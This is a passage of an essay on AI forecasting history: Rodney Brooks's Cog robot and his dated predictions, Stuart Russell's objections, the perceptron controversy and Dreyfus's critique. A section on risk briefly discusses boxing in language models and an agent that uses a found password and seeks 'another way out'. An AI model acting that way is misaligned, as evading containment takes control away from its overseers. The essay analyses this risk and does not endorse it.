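By 1998 Cog had a torso, two arms and a head, with 21 independent movements. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) describes how it learned skills in stages, as an infant does. It first learned which eye movements would center an object in its view, then used this to learn to point its arm at the object. When the team gave Cog a mechanically different head, they reran the same learning program and the robot relearned the eye movements, according to MIT News' *MIT team is building a humanoid robot*. Cog could also find a face, locate the eyes in it, and copy a person who nodded or shook their head.

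Cog's arms are the clearest example of what Brooks meant by using the body instead of a model. A separate oscillator drove each joint and adjusted its rhythm to the forces sensed at that joint. No program coordinated the joints or calculated how the arms would move. When Cog held a slinky toy between its hands, the toy transmitted each arm's movements to the other, and the arms fell into a common rhythm. Without the slinky, they moved independently. The same method let Cog turn a crank.

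Cog learned much more than Herbert, whose behaviors Connell had written by hand, but it learned only skills of perception and movement. Brooks and his colleagues called these skills components of higher-level behaviors, which they were only beginning to put together. Their list of open problems included how a robot could use old skills in new contexts and how subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently. Brooks and Kirsh had both raised similar problems years earlier.

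Work on Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. No single failure seems to have ended the project. It probably ended because it had run well past the five years of the proposal and the students who had built the robot's parts had graduated and moved on to other robots. Success had also been hard to define. Brooks told MIT News early in the project that he would know it had succeeded "when the graduate students feel bad about switching off the robot". He and Stein had written that the main benefits would come from trying to build the robot and not from the finished machine, and by that standard the project could hardly fail. By Bryson's more definite standard, Cog had some of the skills of a six-month-old, such as reaching and looking at faces, but it never learned to talk, as a child of that age goes on to do.

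Cog influenced later robots. Its arms had springs in the joints and yielded when they hit something, so people could work safely beside it. Brooks's later company Rethink Robotics used the same idea in Baxter and Sawyer, upper-body robots that it sold to factories in the thousands between 2012 and 2018. One Sawyer in Oregon had worked for 35,236 hours when its owners shut it down in late 2025. That is a respectable result for Cog's engineering, but nobody expected these factory robots to think.

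### Verdicts on the early commitments

Brooks missed his goal of reaching insect-level intelligence within two years, but this matters little for his theory, since research groups often set optimistic deadlines. His later move from insects straight to humans is more revealing, because his argument from evolution gave him reason to build something like a reptile or a mouse first. By 2018 he was predicting that no AI system would have a continuing existence like a mouse's before 2030.

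Brooks's claim that mobility and acute vision are necessary for higher intelligence has failed. Language models write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, and they did not learn to do so by moving around. Many newer models also train on images, but the early models that showed the first signs of these abilities, such as GPT-3, learned from text alone. Brooks noted in January 2023 that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems, though inconsistent, far exceeded what people had once hoped for from the Turing test.

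Brooks has two possible replies. The first is that the models were trained on text written by people with bodies, and so acquired secondhand what those people learned through their bodies. This is true, and it may explain how the models can have so much knowledge of the physical world without having bodies. But it is a weaker claim than his original one, because it allows a machine without a body to become intelligent as long as embodied creatures have written enough for it to learn from.

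The other reply is that language models are not truly intelligent. Brooks writes that a language model produces something that sounds like an answer rather than answering the question. When he first used ChatGPT, he was adapting an old compiler to a new Apple chip. It gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that had plausible names but did not exist, and it told him so only when he asked for their documentation. One would expect this kind of error from a system whose only contact with the world is through text. Yet Brooks also reports "real progress" in the specialized coding assistants that followed. Many of these can run the code they write and read the error messages, which would show that a function was missing. The assistants needed only contact with a computer, not a body, to correct this kind of mistake, as Etzioni might have expected.

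Nobody has properly tested Brooks's claim that language and reason are rather simple once sensing and moving are in place, because no robot yet senses and moves as well as an animal. But Brooks based the claim on two beliefs, that sensing and moving are very hard and that language and reason depend on them. If both were true, machines should have acquired language last. They acquired it while robots still struggled to open doors, so one of the two beliefs must be wrong.

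The evidence from robots suggests that Brooks was right about the difficulty. His January 2026 review notes that a four-year-old can open an unfamiliar kind of door and close it safely, and that a nine-year-old could do almost everything a delivery driver does on foot, given lighter packages. He knew of no laboratory robot that came close. He also describes a driverless Waymo taxi that came down the steep hill outside his house in November 2025 while a delivery driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the side of a truck. The taxi tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked at it until it stopped or backed away. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

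Brooks is not neutral, since he runs a company that sells a different kind of robot, but his diagnosis that sensing and acting in the physical world are the hard part of intelligence has held up for about forty years. He was wrong to think that language and reasoning had to wait until that part was solved. People who accept his diagnosis today sometimes repeat this mistake by inferring that AI in general is further off than it seems.

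Brooks was wrong that typed input and output were "no longer of interest". His dismissal of neural networks was a more serious mistake than it seemed at the time. He and Stein considered using them for Cog in 1993, but decided that the gap between computation and neuroscience was still too large for a project of that scope. Brooks now writes that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision. In 2012 it became the dominant method for labeling images. This also counted against his theory, because he thought acute vision was one of the abilities that had to come first, through a body. Machines learned to recognize objects mainly from collections of labeled photographs. Recognizing a cup in a photograph is very different from picking one up, so the result does not show that a robot's hands can learn in the same way.

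Brooks's boldest claim was that behavior-based robotics could account for all intelligent behavior. The builders of three-layer robots had found that they needed planners for harder tasks. Brooks designed Cog to prove that planners were unnecessary, but it never reached tasks that hard. His claim remains unproved, and almost nobody is still trying to prove it.

He did better with a more practical hope. In 1990 he wrote that if his strategy did not convince "the arm chair philosophers", its engineering would at least have radically changed the world. One of his examples was a colony of tiny robots that would live on a television screen, draw energy from its electron beam and keep the glass clean. Those robots never came into use, and televisions no longer have electron beams. But Brooks (2026) reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that iRobot has put 55 million cleaning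 robots into homes.

### The dated predictions of 2018

Brooks's later forecasts were mainly about speed. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) observed that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. He then made predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. Most have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, some have the form "by" a certain year, and some combine the two into a window. For the most distant ones he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

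Brooks reviewed all the predictions in January 2026. In late July he marked seven more as settled, some up to 18 months before their dates, because he thought the outcomes were already clear. The table lists nine of the predictions most relevant to AI and robots, with their status as he described it in those two reviews.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
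| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Accurate | Language models took this place in 2023, though they are deep networks themselves |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into obvious patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic | Conversation is fluent, but long-term memory needs extra mechanisms |
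| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Open | Suction grippers are much better, while hands with fingers have improved very slowly |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Product dates "in real danger" | Some home robots navigate well on one level, but none has shown that it can also handle steps |
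| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, settled early | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open | No agreed test |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open | Brooks knows of nothing close |
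| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" | Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like this, but people help the cars remotely |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, settled early | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |

Brooks was more cautious about robots than most people in 2018, but he was still too hopeful. He had expected that a laboratory might by 2026 have shown a robot carrying a package from a van to a spot inside the front door, but he knew of no plausible demonstration. He blames some of the delay in elder-care robots on a lack of funding for basic research. The robots that delivered food in 2026 needed a person to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies.

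Brooks arguably judged his prediction about conversational agents too harshly. He wrote in January 2026 that a language model would need some form of memory beyond the text it is currently working with, and probably continuous updating of the model as well. But ChatGPT has been able since 2024 to save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. This memory is crude and falls well short of what a friend would remember, though the prediction required only long-term context and did not specify how the system should keep it.

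The prediction about the next big thing is the only one in the table about which approach would succeed. Brooks was right about the date, and also right that researchers had already published the key idea. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind language models, appeared in June 2017. But he also predicted in 2018 that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, and that from about 2021 investors would realize they needed something more than deep learning. Instead, the next big thing was deep learning on a much larger scale.

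Brooks had correctly forecast that a next big thing in AI would arrive, but he did not at first recognize language models as that advance. In January 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for a month, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones* (2023) quotes him as saying that people were "completely misjudging some new AI demo" as a sign that everything had changed. A year later he accepted that language models were what he had predicted.

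### How much the scores are worth

A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year is wrong only if it happens before that year. Brooks (2023) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that a prediction of "no earlier than 2019" counts as entirely accurate if the event did not happen in 2018 or before. By this rule, his forecast about a robot helper for elderly people counts as correct, although he now thinks that the robot is "much, much further away" than 2028.

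Brooks does not always follow the rule. He says that his product dates for home navigation may turn out wrong because nobody has demonstrated the ability. But those are also "no earlier than" dates, so a lack of progress can only make them more likely to hold. He seems to think of such a date as his best guess about when something will happen, but to score it as a lower limit. He says he has been right on most counts but a little too optimistic overall, which makes sense only if he is using both standards.

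Still, Brooks's caution in 2018 showed some knowledge, even if the form of his forecasts favored him, because he disagreed with confident experts and turned out to be right. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. His "by" dates, which are riskier, have a weaker record. He expected regular weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, but they are not happening. He also expected at least one major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, which he now considers very unlikely.

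Brooks also scores his own forecasts, which matters most when the meaning of a prediction has shifted. He labels a result "hemming and hawing" when something resembling the predicted event arrives early but falls short of what its promoters promised. By his account, Waymo's San Francisco service appeared about eight years before the date he had given. He does not count it as a miss, because the cars can ask a person for instructions and gig workers come to close doors that passengers leave open. In January 2026 he wrote that people believe a remote worker intervenes every few miles, though the companies do not publish the figure.

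This is a fair point about what "driverless" meant in 2018. However, in July 2026 he counted services with remote helpers when he scored the prediction about 50 cities. That made his forecast easier to refute, but it was still safe because Waymo would have had to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. If he applied the same relaxed definition to the prediction about free choice of pick-up and drop-off, he would have to rely on a smaller objection, that Waymo does not always take passengers exactly where they ask. He has evidence for this from a ride in San Francisco, where Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles by August 2026. The car left him somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. An independent judge might still have marked that prediction as wrong.

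None of this suggests bad faith. Brooks leaves the original wording and dates for anyone to check, and he reports errors that nobody forced him to admit. For example, he says he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. That example also shows that deployment can be much faster than his general rule implies.

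His method helps explain his mixed record. In a 1997 film quoted in Fernholz's *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, he says he likes to find an assumption that everybody shares without noticing and then "negate that thing". This is a good way to discover that a schedule is unrealistic, because a schedule depends on many steps and a critic needs to find only one that will fail. It is less useful for predicting which approach will succeed, because rejecting the popular answer still leaves many others to choose from. Brooks was right in many respects to reject symbolic AI, but he chose the wrong successor. In 2018 he rejected the enthusiasm for deep learning without choosing a successor.

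### What he forecast about danger

In November 2014, Brooks published a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*, in which he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far larger task of building a machine with its own intentions. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. He argued that to do deliberate harm successfully, a machine would also need a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and dexterous hands or other tools to outdo them.

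These requirements apply his views on embodiment to a forecast of danger. "Other tools" could include software, but he otherwise assumes that AI will develop roughly as animals did. He used the same animal scale in 2018, when he gave separate dates for AI to reach the level of a mouse and a dog, and put a six-year-old's understanding of other people beyond his lifetime. Language models do not fit on this scale, because they can explain a contract but have nothing like a mouse's continuous life. Their distance from a lizard is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they could do.

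Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed reassurances of this kind in an online discussion the same month. He wrote that the main concern was machines becoming very good at making decisions, not machines becoming conscious or spiteful. A system that optimizes an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, and people may care a great deal about some of those things. Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

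Russell argues that a machine can be dangerous without being malevolent, as Weld and Etzioni had twenty years earlier with their example of a softbot that deletes files. His argument does not include a date, and the story of Rutherford shows only that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is impossible. Brooks could accept both points and still think that machines skilled enough to be dangerous are centuries away. But he would need an argument about skill, and his 2014 argument was largely about intentions.

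In September 2017 Brooks published an essay on seven common errors in predicting the future of AI. One is to assume that a machine that performs a single task well has the wider competence a person would need for that task. Another is to imagine that a powerful AI will suddenly appear in an otherwise unchanged world, when people would have years of experience with weaker systems and would adapt. He also considered it impossible for a program to be clever enough to undermine human society in pursuit of goals that people gave it, yet not understand that it was causing them problems.

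Russell answered this in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that if the best plan for reaching the given goals causes problems for people, the goals must have left out something those people value. The machine may understand that people will object, but its goals give it no reason to care. Russell is right about the logic, because knowing that an action is harmful is different from having a reason to avoid it. Language models can now usually explain why a plan would upset people, so Brooks's premise that a capable system would know it was doing harm seems more plausible than it did. His conclusion remains less plausible, because whether a system acts on that understanding depends on how developers trained it.

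The point about gradual change is stronger, but it depends on how quickly systems improve and spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse four speeds. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype can build within months. Even software typically needs twenty years or more to reach wide use, and technologies that reshape the world economy have needed over fifty years of continuous deployment. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the mistake of thinking so in all his earlier examples.

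The figure for software looks doubtful, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its release. More importantly, a technology can become dangerous before it is widely adopted. It reshapes an economy only after many businesses have reorganized around it, but a single capable system with passwords it should not have could do serious harm before most businesses had adopted it. Brooks's time scales are a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment or a humanoid in every home, but they are much less reassuring about dangerous agency.

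His newest forecast about risk concerns disembodied models. In March 2025 he posted five predictions, later collected in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which run to the start of 2036. He predicted that language models that can explain which data led to which outputs would be the key to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expected developers to surround the models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He wrote that most of these mechanisms did not exist yet and that "the arms races" would occur over them.

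In his first review, in January 2026, Brooks wrote that companies cannot simply release language models "into the wild as they come straight from training", and that constraining them improves them more reliably than further training does. He mentioned the links to sources in Google's Gemini and the progress of coding assistants as early support. He also reported seeing advertisements on San Francisco buses for a company that offered to help "when your AI goes off leash".

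Most of the harms Brooks describes come from unreliable tools, such as when lawyers and judges relied on precedents that a model had invented. He has not adopted Russell's concern, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that he is especially wary of talk about robots taking over the Earth. But a box that stops a model from inventing legal cases has to catch mistakes, while one that stops an agent from using a password it has found has to withstand a system that may look for another way out. Brooks's prediction does not distinguish between them, so a decade of better citations could make it look correct without showing that anyone can contain an agent.

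## Two comparison cases: perceptrons and Dreyfus's critique

Brooks was right that symbolic AI had neglected sensing and movement, but wrong that higher intelligence would have to start from them. Two older disputes help show whether it is unusual for critics to diagnose a problem well but forecast badly. In one, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT in the 1960s, criticized the perceptron, an early neural network. In the other, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized symbolic AI, including Minsky and Papert's work.

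### How a perceptron learns

Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. According to Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Rosenblatt thought intelligent behavior would probably be hard to formalize, so he wanted a machine that could learn from examples to tell patterns apart.

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias. It outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, it therefore outputs 1 when

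*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0

The learning rule changes the weights and bias only after a mistake. If *t* is the correct output and *y* is the actual one, each weight changes by (*t* − *y*) times its input, and the bias changes by *t* − *y*. If the perceptron outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule raises the bias and the weights of the inputs that were on, and after the opposite mistake it lowers them.

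As an example, suppose a perceptron has to learn "or", which means giving 1 when at least one input is 1. It starts with all its numbers at zero and goes repeatedly through the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It makes four mistakes and then no more:

| Input | Output | Correct output | New *w*₁ | New *w*₂ | New *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
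| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a straight line can separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, the perceptron learning rule always finds such a line after a finite number of corrections. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* calls a learning method with such a proof remarkable for its time.

The guarantee does not cover "exclusive-or", which means giving 1 when exactly one input is 1. Each of the four possible inputs puts a condition on the weights and the bias:

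| Input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0, while adding the first and last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no choice of numbers works, however long the training lasts. On a graph, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

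A second layer solves the problem. One unit can compute "or", another can compute "and" (using *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 > 0), and a final unit can output 1 when the "or" result minus the "and" result is above zero. For the input (1, 1), both results are 1, so the difference is zero. Researchers in the 1960s knew such networks could exist but had no good general method for training them. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, but the examples do not specify a correct output for the middle units.

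### What Minsky and Papert proved

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert analyzed machines with a set of fixed detectors, each looking at some of the points in a picture, and a single trainable unit that weighed the detectors' results. They asked how many points a detector would have to look at for the machine to answer various questions about the picture.

Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are still correct. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd only if at least one detector looks at every point. For two points, the problem is the same as exclusive-or. With 100 points, a detector would need to take in all 100, which defeats the purpose of combining many small pieces of evidence. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some detector must examine a number of points that grows without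 limit as the picture gets larger.

Minsky and Papert also criticized the experiments. In passages that Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had worked on such machines, with "generally disappointing" results, and that performance got worse quickly as tasks became harder. They dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". Rosenblatt's public claims had made him easy to criticize. In 1963 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that he had announced a machine that would listen to any conversation and type it out like a secretary, and that he expected to have it working by the fall.

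Minsky and Papert had no theorem showing that networks with more trainable layers would fail. They saw no reason to think that the attractive features of the simple perceptron, such as its learning guarantee, would carry over to deeper networks. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. A careful reader could see that this was a conjecture, but many people came to remember it as something they had proved.

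### How the question closed and reopened

In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He argues that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, because people can always interpret it in more than one way. In his view, a dispute ends when one side has gathered so many allies, resources and persuasive arguments that the other cannot compete. Researchers then take the winning view for granted and build on it, and the losers find it harder each year to make their case seem plausible.

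*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines what it calls the official history, in which Minsky and Papert showed that neural networks could make no further progress and researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this version to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own authorities and its own way of distributing money. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, he quotes Marvin Denicoff of the US Office of Naval Research as saying that the agency now called DARPA gave symbolic AI far more funding than his own office gave Rosenblatt.

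Timing also mattered, because some of the field's own researchers had already left when the book appeared. The SRI group, for example, had built perceptron-like machines called Minos before it turned to Shakey in 1966. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, so the approach lost its best-known defender soon after the book came out. Papert later objected to being cast as the villain. In his 1980s essay *One AI or Many?*, he mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, but concedes that there was some hostility behind the research.

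Olazaran's account explains well how a conjecture came to be treated as a theorem. It is less convincing as a general theory of science. He argues that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy closes, so it cannot have caused the controversy to close. But no amount of money or persuasion could have made a single-layer perceptron compute exclusive-or. The proof left little room for interpretation, and people could reasonably disagree only about what it implied for other machines.

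Technical progress also helped reopen the question. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers that others had discovered earlier. It replaces each unit's sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the final output. After each example, the program measures the error *E* at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. It then changes every weight *w* by

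−*η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The units in the middle no longer need correct outputs of their own. Exclusive-or was one of the first problems on which Rumelhart's group demonstrated the method.

Dreyfus describes a more impressive example, a network called NETtalk that learned to read English text aloud. Its trainers gave it several pages of text and the correct pronunciation of each letter in context. At first it produced noise, but after many hours of training a native speaker could easily understand it. Dreyfus also recalls that Rumelhart and James McClelland's two-volume book on such networks had 6,000 advance orders when it went on sale in 1986. By then symbolic AI was struggling with common sense, and many of its researchers were ready to try something else.

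Minsky and Papert were right about the weakness of the machines they studied. They were also right that the learning guarantee would not extend to deeper networks, since backpropagation can settle on weights that still give wrong answers. But deeper networks learn very well without a guarantee, and Minsky and Papert's forecast that this line of research would be sterile was wrong. The reversal began 17 years later, and it took another 26 years for deep learning to take over image recognition, in 2012. Brooks, who started building robots shortly before the revival, was one of many people who still considered neural networks outside their field.

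### Dreyfus against rules

Dreyfus began his attack on symbolic AI four years before *Perceptrons*. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a recurring pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus found little sign of either. He compared the field to alchemists whose early success in distilling quicksilver from what looked like dirt kept them believing, through centuries of failure, that their methods could turn lead into gold.

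Dreyfus's main argument was about relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that excluded most of them in advance would sometimes miss the decisive one. He thought people keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness without going through them one by one.

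Dreyfus argued that adding rules to specify which facts matter would not solve this problem, because those rules depend on the context and a program needs further rules to recognize the context. For example, to identify two dots in a picture as eyes, it must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must separate the features from the shadows, which depends on a still wider context, and so on. This regress is closely related to what philosophers call the frame problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond appropriately to what is relevant in a given context. Wheeler reports that Dreyfus traced the problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behavior.

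Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave a good answer to the example of the race. A person who has not heard about the jockey's quarrel will lose the bet too, so the example shows at most that a machine will sometimes fail where some human succeeds, not that it cannot have ordinary human competence. But somebody still had to find a way for programs to pick out relevant facts as well as an ordinary person does.

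Dreyfus thought people manage this through skilled coping, the ability to respond well to a situation without working out what to do. His brother Stuart described how it develops. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules, such as rules about the value of each piece. With experience, the player starts to notice features that depend on the whole position, and for a grandmaster the right move often simply comes to mind. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading symbolic AI researcher, argued that experts must still be following the old rules unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that this was like claiming cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

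This led Dreyfus to argue, in the 1972 first edition of his book, that recognizing complex patterns is a bodily skill. To feel that a cloth is silk, for example, a person has to move a hand in the right way and expect certain sensations. He thought people acquire such skills by moving about until something works and then repeating it, without calculating positions and angles. Because he considered pattern recognition basic to all intelligent behavior, he concluded that artificial intelligence was possible only if someone could build an artificial agent with a body. He saw no reason in principle why such an agent could not be built from components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he doubted that a digital computer could control it.

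More than a decade before Brooks, Dreyfus claimed that intelligence requires a body, and his requirement was stricter. A robot with wheels and sonars would not have met it, since he thought people find things relevant because of human needs and a human way of life.

### The chess game

The best-known episode in this dispute is a game of chess that Dreyfus lost. In 1965 he had written, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also described how a ten-year-old novice beat a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment.

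Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do. He complained that Alvin Toffler, in the bestseller *Future Shock*, took him to mean that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. The wording of Dreyfus's paper supports him, although the paper also mentions a 1957 program that had played two "passable amateur games".

Papert replied that Dreyfus had surely meant the remark to have some significance beyond the state of chess programs that year. This is also fair, since Dreyfus had used chess as evidence for a general limit and wrote in the same paper that "the boundary is near". In 1972 he noted that Mac Hack had lost every tournament game in the previous two years and seemed to have stopped improving. He added that the limitations of digital computers gave reason to expect this.

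In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Simon's forecast was thirty years too early, but the limit that Dreyfus expected never appeared. Papert had identified the flaw in Dreyfus's reasoning in 1968, when he accused him of judging all digital computers by "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology" and asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert and Minsky could have asked the same question about neural networks in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

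Dreyfus was more perceptive about how people play. He wrote in 1972 that chess programs needed something like a master's way of seeing promising and threatening areas of the board. The strongest programs now do roughly what he described, combining search with a neural network that evaluates positions without explicit rules.

### How his forecasts fared

In the same 1972 book, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and said which ones a digital computer could handle. This classification is the most testable version of his critique.

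| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, trial and error in a maze | Possible | Correct |
| Simple formal problems | Tic-tac-toe, proofs by a mechanical procedure | Possible | Correct |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, proofs that need intuition | Only partly possible | Programs beat the best players and prove important new theorems |
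| Nonformal activity | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognition of varied and distorted patterns | Impossible | Neural networks do all of these |

His defenders can point out that the systems in the last row are not the kind he was attacking. Nobody wrote rules for them, and Dreyfus himself said in 1992 that computers simulating neural networks do not count as physical symbol systems. In 1965 he had quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus had concluded that progress in the hardest areas would require an entirely different sort of computer, and that the only existing prototype was the brain. Neural networks run on digital computers, so he was wrong that a different machine would be needed, though his objection to hand-written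 rules was sound.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) reach a similar verdict in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, especially on the ambiguity of language, the importance of context and the coming loss of optimism, and they stress that he was often right for the right reasons. They think his main mistake was pushing his conclusions to extremes, and they cite chess, machine translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as tasks that digital computers had since mastered or at least learned to do usefully. They also credit him with foreseeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, which is a little generous, since Mac Hack won a few tournament games within about two years.

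Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether anyone in 1965 should have believed Dreyfus. He was an outsider with no background in computing who contradicted nearly all the experts, and they think people had good reason to find his claims implausible. They conclude that AI researchers should have lowered their confidence and watched whether the pattern he described continued, advice that would also have helped Dreyfus.

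By 2007 Dreyfus felt he had won his dispute with symbolic AI. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying, "I figure I won and it's over". But he was not satisfied with symbolic AI's successors. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) is named for the philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose account of everyday skill had inspired Dreyfus. In it, he called Brooks's approach an important advance because Brooks's robots responded to the world itself instead of to an internal model. He objected, however, that they responded only to fixed features their sensors could detect and that they did not learn. He thought Brooks had avoided the frame problem instead of solving it.

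The complaint about learning was too harsh, since one of Brooks's six-legged robots had learned to walk and Cog had learned to reach for things. But the complaint about relevance was fair, because Herbert treated a can the same way whatever else was going on in the office. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need a model of a body much like ours, with our needs and desires, before what matters to us could matter to it. Language models now often pick out what matters in a conversation without any of that, although they learned to do so from people who had bodies and needs.

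Dreyfus also had an early chance to judge neural networks, the approach that eventually succeeded. In 1972 he cited Minsky and Papert against perceptrons and called the enthusiasm for perceptrons a perfect example of mistaking a first step for progress towards the goal. Twenty years later he welcomed the revival of neural networks as an answer to people who asked what could produce intelligence if not symbols and rules. But he thought the approach was probably "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

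His reason was that a network may learn something other than what its trainers intend. He told the story of an army network that seemed to detect tanks hidden in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were all taken in sunshine. Nobody has confirmed that this experiment took place, but much larger networks still have the same problem. Dreyfus inferred that a network would need to share our common sense before it could generalize as we do, and that it might have to resemble the human brain in size and structure to do so. Developers instead gave networks far more data and computing power, and the networks acquired a good deal of common sense without anyone first explaining what it was.

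## Language-model agents: goal pursuit without a body

The network in Dreyfus's tank story learned the wrong pattern, but it could only mislabel photographs. A language model connected to a computer can act on what it has learned. In the 2010s, before such systems existed, writers on AI safety disagreed about whether developers would need to build them and about what would make an advanced AI pursue goals, but none of the leading proposals required a body.

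### Tools and agents

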